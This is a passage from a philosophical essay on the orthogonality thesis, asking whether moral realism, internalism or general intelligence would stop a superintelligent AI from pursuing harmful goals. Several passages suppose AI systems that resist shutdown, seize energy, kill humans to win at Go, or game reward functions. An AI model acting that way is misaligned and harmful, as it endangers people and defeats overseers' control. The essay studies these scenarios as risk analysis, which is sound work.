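Expressivists can explain the normative language more easily, because they don't need any special facts to do it. When an expressivist says that people ought to take the means to their ends or give up those ends, she is expressing disapproval of the incoherent combination of keeping an end and not taking the means to it. But if "instrumentally rational" expresses an attitude, two people could agree about everything a machine will ever do and still disagree about whether it is instrumentally rational. An expressivist who wants to forecast the machine's behaviour will have to separate the descriptive part of the claim that it is instrumentally rational from the attitude.

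The Kantian accepts the instrumental requirement and, if she follows Korsgaard, holds that it applies only to agents for whom some ends are also required. She must then deny that a machine could be subject to this requirement but to none about its ends. She can still accept that someone could build a paperclip maximiser. It might be subject to both requirements and regularly violate the moral one, or it might be subject to neither and be a very dangerous mechanism that is not an agent in her sense.

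An argument that uses the requirement is therefore not premise-neutral, since a thorough error theorist denies one of its premises. The requirement is also a poor basis for a forecast, even for people who accept it. An agent can satisfy it by either taking the means or giving up the end, so a machine could comply perfectly by giving up its goal of making paperclips. To predict that the machine will seek resources, one also has to know which of the two it will do.

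### What the skill reading gives up

Hampton's and Korsgaard's arguments do not apply to the skill reading, because they are about a norm and a claim about skill does not contain one. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* classes the question of how someone can achieve what she wants as theoretical, because it is about what is the case. Finlay similarly takes the sentence "in order to achieve this, you must do that" to report that the first thing is impossible without the second. An error theorist can believe such sentences as readily as a realist can.

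One might object that the word "skill" brings norms back in. A good planner predicts well, and predicting well seems to involve believing what the evidence supports, which sounds like a requirement. Mintoff's comparison with deduction makes this worry natural, since instrumental and theoretical norms may raise the same questions about authority. But Bostrom can treat theoretical rationality as a skill too. He can compare two planners by how often their predictions come true and how often their plans would bring about a given goal if someone carried them out, without claiming that anyone ought to believe the evidence or follow the plan.

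A purely descriptive account of instrumental rationality implies nothing about what an agent ought to do, or has reason to do. Korsgaard raises this problem in her lecture on egoism, where she criticises the view that rational principles merely describe the effects of certain judgements on the will. On that view, someone who says "you really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means only that you would feel motivated to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it, so the advice becomes a conditional prediction. Korsgaard thinks this disqualifies the view as an account of practical reason, and she may well be right. A forecaster can still use the view, since he wants a prediction, but he has to show that the agent would be moved by what it understood.

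On the skill reading alone, however, he cannot say that a superintelligence would have a reason to resist being switched off, or that it would be irrational to let people change its goals. To say that it has such a reason, he would need to add that it has reason to pursue its final goal and that this reason passes to the means. A value-based theorist will deny that it has reason to make paperclips, even if that is its final goal. Philosophers who accept that reasons pass from ends to means disagree about how. For example, eating a sandwich and killing oneself would both end hunger pangs, but many people doubt that a hungry man has any reason at all to kill himself.

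Bostrom writes of an intelligent agent recognising its true instrumental reasons, but his definition of intelligence supports only the claim that the agent is more likely to recognise what would in fact further its goals. Error theorists and realists can assess that claim on the same evidence, but it does not imply that the agent would be right to act on what it recognises.

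## Whether moral knowledge would move a skilled planner

A moral realist can accept Bostrom's definition of intelligence and still predict that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would learn that destroying a hospital is wrong and leave the hospital alone. Her prediction rests on four premises:

1. Existence: there are moral facts.
2. Discovery: any agent good enough at prediction and learning would come to know them.
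3. Motivation: knowing them gives an agent some motivation to act accordingly.
4. Priority: this motivation outweighs the agent's other goals.

She needs all four claims to rule out a highly intelligent machine with bad goals. Without existence, there is no fact about wrongness for the machine to learn, even if it learns everything else about the hospital, including how badly people want to keep it. Without discovery, destroying the hospital is wrong but the machine never finds out, just as a brilliant physicist may never find out who her great-grandfather was. Without motivation, the machine knows that destroying the hospital is wrong but doesn't care. Without priority, it cares a little but destroys the hospital anyway because its other goals matter more to it.

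Philosophers take some of these premises seriously. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism and 45 per cent towards its denial. Realism would give the objector the premise that moral facts exist, and internalism the premise that moral judgements motivate. She would still need to show that the planner would discover those facts and give moral motives priority over its other goals.

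Whether moral facts exist may be harder to separate than it seems from whether they would be discovered. As Hassan explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers have argued that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. A realist who accepts this has to expect such people to agree eventually, which gives her some reason to expect that a superintelligence would come to agree with them, if it is rational in the relevant sense. Realists who think that moral facts might never be discovered have to reject the argument.

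Moral discovery and moral motivation are easier to separate, even in people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether humanity will reach a very good future, asks both whether people will converge on the right moral view and whether those who do will be motivated to promote what is good. Similarly, Lu would say an AI has its own ethics only if it could work out moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. A system might work out moral principles without intending to act on them.

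### Tendencies and guarantees

Discovery, motivation and priority must hold for every sufficiently skilled agent to rule out a bad superintelligence, but they need only tend to hold to show that one is unlikely. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues for the weaker conclusion. It assumes realism and claims that intelligence is causally correlated with having true beliefs, including moral ones. It also claims that believing something is wrong is a good reason and motivator for not doing it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

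The post argues against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. It concedes that the argument does not work against a weaker claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that at least one possible agent design optimises for paperclips.

The post gives two arguments that moral beliefs constrain goals. The first is that if an ideally rational agent judges something wrong, it necessarily has a decisive reason not to adopt it as an end. But an agent can plan well without being ideally rational. The second is that the judgement gives a sufficiently rational agent some motivation not to adopt that end, but by the post's own account, other motivations could outweigh it.

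Weak tendencies also get weaker when chained together. Suppose that intelligence correlates with true moral belief at 0.5, that true moral belief correlates with good goals at 0.5, and that intelligence affects goals in no other way. In the simplest linear model, intelligence then correlates with good goals at 0.25, which would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in goals. If realism is true, that is a reason for slightly more optimism, but it is much too weak to show that an intelligent AI is "likely to be moral".

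### Which premise each of Bostrom's replies denies

The Humean theory of motivation, if true, would rule out the objection's motivation premise. But the objector probably rejects that theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the theory is false.

The first is that an agent might have standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength". On this view, moral beliefs motivate the agent, but its other desires can outweigh them. The claim that something could have desires that strong is mainly about psychology or engineering, and it conflicts only with metaethical theories on which moral motivation always wins. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, expects a staunch realist to hold such a theory. A staunch realist may do so, but very few philosophers would agree.

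*Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, reproduces Danaher's assessment. In the discussion below it, a participant complains that Bostrom is splitting hairs. The participant argues that we can measure the strength of a motivation only against other motivations, so to say that desires could overwhelm motivating beliefs is to say that the Humean theory is close enough to true. I think this goes too far, or at least hides a real difference. If a woman cancels a holiday because she believes she owes her sister a visit, an anti-Humean can say that the belief alone moved her, and also that she might still have gone on the holiday if she had wanted it more. A Humean has to reject the first claim.

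Bostrom's second way is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent might not discover any of the beliefs that motivate on their own. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and so need not produce minds that track the truth. Likewise, a machine might achieve its goals without true beliefs. The comparison is not very persuasive for beliefs in general, since a planner with false beliefs about steel will make fewer paperclips. It works better for moral beliefs, because it is much less obvious that a planner needs those.

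Whether a skilled planner needs to know moral facts depends on what those facts are like, so denying that it does is partly a metaethical claim. If the wrongness of an act consists in something like its effect on people's well-being, a machine that predicts people accurately will probably learn the relevant facts, though it may not label them "wrong". If moral facts are unlike anything in science and have no effects, a machine could predict everything that ever happens without knowing them. Bostrom's second way is therefore much easier to accept for realists who hold the second view of moral facts than for those who hold the first.

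The third way is to build an optimisation process so alien that it has no clear counterparts to human beliefs and desires. A moral belief would then have nothing in it to motivate, so the discovery and motivation premises would not apply. This is a claim about which minds are possible, not specifically about morality. The idea fits awkwardly with a definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, because whatever lets a system predict the weather looks much like a belief about the weather. Danaher finds such a machine hard to imagine but allows that it might be possible.

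Bostrom's reply is also that a skilled planner might not discover moral facts, in this case because it might lack the faculty for comprehending them, but he fully grants that knowing them would motivate it. His reply amounts to the epistemological claim that people need more than skill at prediction and planning to understand right and wrong. A realist can accept this claim if they think moral knowledge comes through sympathy or a trained sensibility, but not if they think we learn about cruelty in much the same way as we learn about nutrition.

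### Whether predicting people requires knowing what is right

A missing faculty may also make the machine less skilled. People would try hard to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so it would have to predict what they would do. If what people do depends on the moral truth, the machine would have to learn that truth to predict them well. If the truth is also intrinsically motivating, learning it would change what the machine does. On this argument, Bostrom's concession that moral facts might motivate whoever comprehends them would remove a large region of his graph, where high intelligence goes with goals that harm people.

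The argument does not apply to a machine that has no need to predict people. This could be because its goal was to count sand on an uninhabited planet, because people would notice its project too late to interfere, or because it was so powerful that nothing people did could make a difference. People worry most about the last kind of machine, but a machine would ordinarily have to get past people before it became that powerful.

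The argument is weak where it moves from predicting people to knowing what is right, because what people do depends on what they *believe* to be right. An atheist historian can explain why medieval knights went on crusade, and could have predicted it, without believing that God wanted them to go. A machine that plans to demolish a hospital needs to know that the nurses will barricade the doors because they think the demolition is wrong, and it can know this whether or not they are correct. Knowing the moral truth would improve its predictions only if it helped the machine foresee something it could not infer from people's present beliefs and feelings, such as which of their opinions will change over the next two centuries. It may help with that, since someone who knew in 1700 that slavery was wrong may have had a better idea than her neighbours of where opinion was heading. But foresight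 about long-term changes in opinion would not help the machine much in dealing with the nurses.

### What internalism says about an unmoved machine

Dung grants the objector more than Bostrom does in his first two replies. Dung accepts that moral realism and motivational internalism are true and that a superintelligence would be excellent at answering moral questions, but he still denies that it must be moral.

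Dung argues that internalism tells us when we are entitled to call something a moral judgement, not what moral judgements will cause. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on promising, give her students sound advice and be entirely unmoved by any of it. The internalist need only deny that she genuinely judges broken promises to be wrong. Internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine's moral judgements are not genuine, which Dung says "is not comforting."

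Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people only if they meet a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might well fail to meet that condition.

Dung's reply shows that "know" is ambiguous. If knowing the moral facts means being able to give the right answers, a superb learner may well come to know them, but internalism does not imply that this kind of knowledge motivates. If it means making moral judgements that have motivation built in, the knowledge does motivate, but nobody has shown that a superb learner would acquire it. The objector needs a single sense of "know" that makes both the discovery premise and the motivation premise true.

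Dung says that the professor's failure to make genuine moral judgements is independent of her intelligence. A realist who rejects the Humean theory could reply that the professor has missed something about promises, just as a man who can predict exactly when an audience will laugh may still not see what is funny. In that case moral understanding is a kind of knowledge, and a machine without it has something left to learn. I think this is the realist's best answer, but it does little to show that a skilled planner would acquire that knowledge. The man who misses the joke is no worse at predicting the laughter, and prediction is what planning skill requires. The realist still has to explain why more of that skill would eventually give the machine moral understanding.

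### What someone who denies orthogonality has to accept

Armstrong instead asks what would follow if no highly intelligent agent could have some goal G. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G could then exist. A being with unlimited resources and goal G would fail if it tried to design one, and so would a human society that badly wanted to succeed and had a million years to do it. No reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce a highly efficient intelligence that followed G. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", which is surely right, since they cover every possible agent.

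Armstrong's theoretical case rests on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. He says it reaches its goals more successfully than any other agent, up to a finite constant. No computer could run AIXI, and its computable approximations would need enormous resources. If AIXI comes to know the moral facts while learning to predict its rewards, it goes on maximising its reward regardless, so the motivation premise or the priority premise is false. If it never comes to know them, the most successful possible planner does not need them, so the discovery premise is false. A realist and an error theorist can both accept this reasoning. The objector could say that AIXI is not really an agent, but then she is no longer talking about intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

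AIXI does not show that every design could have every goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that a computable relative of AIXI can only have goals that are functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that giving it the goal of creating massive diamonds would not be easy. The entry therefore presents the thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs. One intelligent agent that is indifferent to morality is enough to rule out the idea that intelligence guarantees goodness.

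For machines that people could build, Armstrong's most useful example is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects it to an AI with goal G and only human intelligence. The second AI asks the oracle what each action it is considering would lead to, then picks the one that would best achieve G. Together they make a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who thinks such a system is impossible must also think that nobody could build the oracle. The objector can accept this and say that an oracle would know that destroying hospitals is wrong, and so would refuse to help or would lie. But she then has to claim that accurate predictors always have motives of their own, which is hard to believe of a machine for answering questions.

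Armstrong also imagines a kind and very intelligent AI that would work towards G for a day if it expected a large enough reward afterwards. Its owners could switch it off at the end of the day, withhold the reward and start a fresh copy in the morning. To rule this out, he says, the objector has to believe that people could create an algorithm that performs these actions if they leave it on afterwards, but not one that does so if they are going to switch it off.

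*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these arguments address only the claim that all superintelligences *must* end up with one of a small set of goals. Even if every item on Armstrong's list were false, high intelligence could still correlate strongly with certain motivations, for example if nearly all developers wanted friendly machines and these were no harder to make than unfriendly ones. The post adds that a link between intelligence and goals could exist even if it seems odd, since physical laws would also have seemed wildly improbable to anyone who guessed at them long before their discovery.

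The criticism is fair if someone uses Armstrong's list to predict what goals superintelligent machines will probably have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That complaint could be correct about the machines people will build, even if every such separation is possible in principle. But it is less fair to Armstrong, who introduced a draft of his paper by saying that it would succeed if it forced his opponents to give positive arguments. The four premises are such an argument. They also answer his question of why machines that miss the goals their designers aimed for should all miss in the same direction. If there are moral facts that every superintelligence learns and obeys, those facts determine the direction.

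### Goals stated in moral terms

The machine's goal has so far had nothing to do with morality, but "more or less any final goal" includes the goal of doing what is morally right. Bostrom discusses the proposal to give a machine this goal in his later book. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes his reason for the proposal, which is that people understand right and wrong imperfectly and a superintelligence could understand them better.

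A machine whose goal is to do what is right cannot work out the means to its end without moral inquiry, whereas a paperclip maximiser can consult a description of a paperclip. The machine has to find out, for example, whether breaking a promise to save a stranger's leg is right before it can plan to do it, and if it gets the answer wrong, it fails by its own standard. In this case the objector no longer needs the motivation and priority premises, because the designers have supplied the motivation. She still needs the existence premise, and she needs the machine to be able to discover the moral facts.

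A forecast of what the machine will do therefore depends heavily on metaethics. If realism is true and the moral facts are within its reach, the machine will investigate them and act on what it finds. If the error theory is true, it will eventually conclude that no action is right, and its goal will give it no guidance on what to do next. If expressivism is true, someone has to decide whose attitudes count before the machine can investigate anything, and it may end up studying what its designers would approve of after long reflection. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* warns against assuming that ethics can be objective only if moral realism is true, so there may be other options, but metaethics seems to make a difference on all of them. More modest goals raise the same problem. A machine that pursues "improve human well-being" has to form a view of what well-being is.

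The orthogonality thesis survives all of this, since it is only the claim that such a goal can go with high intelligence. Bostrom's reply about a missing faculty holds up less well. If intelligence is skill at serving whatever goals one is given, then a machine that cannot grasp moral facts is bad at serving some of them. A paperclip maximiser offered a billion paperclips for doing the right thing in a hundred hard cases would have a strong incentive to learn ethics, but it would fail if it lacked the faculty. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky reverses the bribe. He says that if an alien offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, they would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a lot of them. His example shows that an agent can use its skill to serve a foreign goal when it is able to learn what the goal requires.

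Bostrom partly anticipates the problem by allowing that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. Morality could be one of the domains where it falls short. This position is consistent, but it means that "intelligence" no longer covers skill at serving all goals equally, and that an agent without a moral faculty is slightly less intelligent than an otherwise identical agent that has one.

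### Häggström's concession

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but concedes that moral realism might defeat the argument. He imagines a superintelligent Go player that works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments but does not care, because it wants to win at Go. If the Ten Commandments were the objective moral truth, the player might act differently, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn this and the knowledge compelled it to obey. He calls this combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It is the same as the four premises, except that it treats motivation and priority as one condition.

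The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook, see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, since its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across something worthier. He now accepts that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which is part of what the Tall Order denies.

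The same difficulty affects another of Dung's arguments. He says that however well a paperclip maximiser reasons about morality, its final goal will not change, since changing it would not normally produce more paperclips. That follows if only things that serve the machine's existing goals can motivate it. But anti-Humeans deny this, because they think moral beliefs can motivate by themselves. Dung is careful to make his conclusion conditional on the claim they deny, but a reader who overlooks the condition may think he has refuted anti-Humeanism, when he has only said what follows if it is false.

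Häggström also credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, in which a machine that revises its own goal might settle on one of a moderate number of goals, some much better for people than others. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the machine could settle on almost any goal, and the Tall Order suggests that it would always settle on the same one. In the intermediate case, designers would have to start the machine with a goal near one of the good ones.

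Even if a superintelligence's goals did settle on the one true morality, the result might be bad for humanity. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's later book on what would follow if that morality were hedonistic utilitarianism. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are not very efficient by that measure. So even if the four premises are true and guarantee a moral superintelligence, there is no guarantee that anyone would survive it.

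### Putting numbers on the premises

Häggström concludes that people should give the Tall Order a probability strictly between zero and one, which lowers their estimate of the risk from superintelligent AI but not to zero. He admits that nobody is sure how to assign probabilities to metaethical claims. The figures below are only illustrative and concern superintelligent machines that people might actually build. Each figure is the reader's confidence in a premise, assuming the premises above it are true.

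| Premise | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Discovery | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Motivation | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Priority | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.036 | 0.204 |

The figures have to be conditional because the premises are not independent. Dung notes that realists seem more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so multiplying the survey's 65 per cent by its 41 per cent would probably overestimate how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism.

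Reader A thinks there is less than a 4 per cent chance that the objection is sound, while Reader B puts the chance at about 20 per cent. They may agree about everything in computer science and differ only in their philosophy. If nothing else could prevent a superintelligence from having bad goals, Reader A's confidence that it could have them is 0.964 and Reader B's is 0.796. Reader B's confidence would rise to 1 if she became certain that there are no moral facts, and fall to 0.76 if she became certain that there are.

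Confidence-neutrality therefore fails for both readers, though only slightly for Reader A, whose confidence would fall to 0.928 if she became certain of realism. Compatibility with realism still holds, since both readers think realism could be true while a superintelligence has bad goals. Premise-neutrality towards realism also holds, as long as the argument for orthogonality doesn't rely on the Humean theory or on a view of moral knowledge that some realists reject. But no argument for orthogonality can be neutral towards someone who accepts all four premises, because together they contradict its conclusion.

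A person can also reason in the opposite direction, from machines to metaethics. If the four premises are true of every machine people could build, then nobody could build Armstrong's oracle and connect it to an AI with bad goals. Reader B must therefore assign at least a 20.4 per cent chance to the claim that nobody could build such a system. If that strikes her as far too high, she should lower her confidence in at least one of the premises, which she could do without giving up her realism.

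## Whether skill in choosing means is all the intelligence the argument needs

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence helps to protect the orthogonality thesis from moral realists, but the thesis is only half of the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other half is about power, and people who argue for it often seem to have a broader kind of intelligence in mind. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the whole argument roughly as follows:

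1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call the first premise the "singularity claim", after the supposed point at which machines overtake people. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true if read charitably, but that this requires giving "intelligence" a different meaning in each, which makes the argument invalid. An old fallacy has the same flaw: feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Each premise is true in a different sense of "light", but the conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers.

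In the singularity claim, superintelligence means more of the same intelligence that humans have. Bostrom's later book defines it as intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence.

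Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what is true of instrumental intelligence need not be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that it carries over, and point out that the thesis would then hold only for a part of general intelligence. They are right that this is not enough. Nurses need physical strength, and any degree of strength can go with any attitude to sick people, but it doesn't follow that any degree of skill as a nurse can.

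The argument could work with a weaker second premise. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the forum post that introduced the paper, the argument's conclusion is only that a superintelligence is possible and might have a goal at odds with human existence. That conclusion requires only that superintelligence be compatible with some bad goals. But this version still needs "intelligence" to have the same sense throughout, so Müller and Cannon test each sense in both premises.

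### General intelligence in both premises

If both premises concern general intelligence, the singularity claim is as plausible as before, but Müller and Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to believe. People can reflect on their goals, so an intellect that greatly exceeds theirs should be able to do so too. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask herself whether that was a good way to spend her life, and stop. A defender of the thesis might resist in four ways:

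- Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they would not do it.
- They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
- They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This evidence refutes the four claims only if they are about every intelligent agent. The orthogonality thesis requires much less, since it is true if an agent with great general intelligence *could* reflect on a bad goal and keep it. Human behavior is also some evidence for this, because clever people have thought hard about cruel ambitions and still pursued them. Müller and Cannon could answer that a superintelligence would reflect better than these people did. But then they need a reason to think that better reflection leads to better goals, and the fact that people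 reflect is not such a reason.

Müller and Cannon also ask whether the thesis could be saved by assuming relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If relativism were true, no agent, however intelligent, could discover by reflection that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon object that anyone who relies on relativism ought to say so and defend it, and that nobody has. They add that relativists could call human extinction bad only by their own ethical standards, and could not discuss it with someone who disagreed.

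Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical about moral realism, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the expressivist Simon Blackburn, who says he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies. So someone who rejects realism need not be a relativist of the kind Müller and Cannon describe. An expressivist can call extinction a catastrophe and argue with people who welcome it, without assuming that a machine would come to agree with her just because it is intelligent.

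The other possible assumption is that a machine might see what is right and not be motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumption would need defending, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The second point seems mistaken. The thesis allows for a machine that understands morality, is unmoved by it and wants paperclips, so assuming that such a machine is possible means assuming part of the thesis.

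### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis stands but the singularity claim becomes doubtful. Müller and Cannon think some machines are already superintelligent in this sense, such as the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but these systems don't threaten humanity. A chess program is very good at choosing moves but has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like.

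The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described how a chess computer could become dangerous. It might work out that it would play better with more computing power, that it needs electricity, and that its surest way to win is to take all the energy for itself or kill everyone. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is no longer thinking only about chess moves. It has moved from one "frame", or view of what is relevant to the problem, to a wider one, and they regard this as a mark of general intelligence. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as a battle changes, and may decide to lose it in order to win the war, while a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders.

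They conclude that instrumental intelligence becomes dangerous only when someone widens it until it looks like general intelligence. They also ask why a machine that can realise that its power supply is relevant to chess would never realise that it is relevant to reflect on its goals.

They illustrate the problem with a vastly improved AlphaGo, which wants only to win at Go. Defenders of the usual argument expect it to have thoughts like these:

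- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances.

But they supposedly do not expect it to have thoughts like these:

- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

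Müller and Cannon say that the line between the two lists "seems to be arbitrary".

Müller and Cannon's example of the general suggests that the line between choosing means and questioning ends is less arbitrary than it looks. When she gives up the battle, she revises a goal she had only for the sake of winning the war, so her decision is instrumental, however wide her view. Asking whether the war was worth winning would be different, and many good generals never ask. Similarly, the Go machine widens its range of means when it considers bribery, but it questions its end when it considers whether anything is more important than Go. Müller and Cannon treat both as steps into a wider frame. But an agent that judges relevance by what helps it win has a reason to take the first step and, in most circumstances, no reason to take the second.

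This shows that Müller and Cannon need the further premise that a machine with wide enough views about means will also question its ends and be moved by the answer. That premise may still be true, since minds that can think about anything may not limit their curiosity to means, and human minds plainly don't.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström wants to keep instrumental intelligence in both premises. He rules out two of the four possibilities about reflection. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can do. He also rejects the possibility that a machine revises its goals but does not act on the new ones, because in AI theory a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

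Häggström says that a superintelligence would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. How often it would reflect on its final goal is much less clear. People seem to reflect on their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on how people design the machine. He thinks it would rarely revise its final goal, because it would judge any proposed change by the goal it already had.

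He then denies that there are two kinds of intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, and he proposes to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample. Moral reasoning is not a counterexample, because it is useful to anyone who wants to win a debate on euthanasia or advise a hospital. A machine that excels at reaching goals of every kind will therefore be good at moral reasoning too.

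This is a strong reply to the charge that the two premises concern different abilities, but a weaker reply to the worry behind it. An agent that can use an ability to serve a goal may also use it even when doing so does not serve that goal. A man may study history to win a pub quiz and come to care more about the past than about the quiz. Müller and Cannon could therefore accept that moral reasoning is an instrumental skill and still suspect that an agent with a lot of it would end up with different goals. Their claim would then be about how the skill changes the agent, which a definition cannot refute.

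Häggström answers the puzzle about the Go machine by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. People can consider whether it is better to keep promises, so it is wrong to say that a superintelligence cannot.

But an agent can consider a proposition without being led to accept it. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese. The more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to accept this, because intelligence involves avoiding false conclusions as well as reaching true ones. So if the Go machine does not accept that promise-keeping is better, its intelligence may be the reason, depending on whether the proposition is true.

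Häggström thinks it is false that killing everyone has negative utility for the machine. For an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if it would leave the number of wins unchanged. Likewise, keeping a promise is no better than breaking it if the machine wins just as often either way. He adds that people's greater flexibility about their goals need not be a sign of greater intelligence. It may come from confusion about what they really want, whereas the machine knows what it wants.

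### Whether "better" is relative to the agent's goal

Häggström asks whether this amounts to an unjustified assumption of subjectivism, the view that what is better depends on the attitudes or goals of whoever is judging. He has a good defence for reading "utility" as how well an outcome satisfies an agent's own preferences, since that is the word's technical meaning in decision theory.

The defence does not extend to "better". When a woman says that it is better to keep a promise, she doesn't seem to mean that keeping it helps her win at Go or serves whatever goals her listener has. A superintelligence that understands English will know this. If it rejects what she says because keeping promises doesn't raise its win rate, either it has misunderstood her or subjectivism is true. So this step of Häggström's reply does assume subjectivism, at least about the word "better", and a moral realist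 need not accept it.

Metaethical positions differ on the promise. A realist can say that keeping it really is better, and that a machine with enough insight might come to believe this. An error theorist will agree with Häggström that the claim is false, but she thinks it is false for everyone. An expressivist will say only that the machine lacks the attitude to promises that accepting the claim involves. Häggström's suggestion that human flexibility is a kind of confusion is not neutral either, because if there are truths about which ends are worth having, a person who keeps changing her mind about her ends may be looking for those truths.

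Häggström can give up the subjectivist step without losing much. He can accept that the Go machine understands every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, and even believes the true ones, and claim only that none of the moral ones will change what it does unless they affect its chances of winning. The line between the two lists would then separate thoughts that affect its decisions from thoughts that don't. This version is no longer about what "better" means, but it assumes that moral beliefs would not motivate such a machine, which contradicts his own Moral Realism Tall Order.

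### Whether moral ability comes with intelligence

Dung discusses the objection that, however we define intelligence, the ability to think morally may be so entangled with other abilities in real minds that nobody could produce one without the other. He draws this objection from Müller and Cannon and from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a highly intelligent system's responsiveness to ethics without seriously damaging its responsiveness to evidence.

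Railton's suggestion is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, as Dung notes, because it does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral. It would still matter a great deal if the machines people are likely to build turned out to be moral by default. The suggestion is about how minds learn, so anyone can accept it whatever they think about moral facts.

Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral ability. A superintelligence could have moral ability without being motivated to act on it, like the professor of moral philosophy in his example who is unmoved by morality. This answers Müller and Cannon's version of the objection better than Railton's, because being "responsive" to ethical considerations can mean either noticing them or being moved by them. A child who learns to notice that her brother is crying usually also learns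 to mind. If Railton is conjecturing that this kind of concern develops together with general competence, he is linking intelligence to motivation, and Dung's distinction does not rule out that link.

Dung also has to explain why people change their final goals if superintelligent machines would not. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems hard to accept, because people have starved themselves to death for political causes, and it is odd to say that their only final goals were things like eating and breathing.

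His better answer is that machines may get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does, and train the system to maximize its score. They can train systems to excel at more or less any reward function, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. But Dung acknowledges that rewards must be frequent enough for the system to learn from. A system rewarded only for finished paperclips might never learn enough to make one. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems, and that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

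In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues more generally that intelligence is value-laden from the start. Living things have to sustain themselves, and natural selection has given them ways to tell what helps them from what harms them. Animals evolved to spit out bitter berries because those that ate them tended to die of poisoning. Their perception is similarly selective, picking out dangers and opportunities and largely ignoring the background. On this account, knowledge and values evolved together, and values filter out what isn't worth thinking about.

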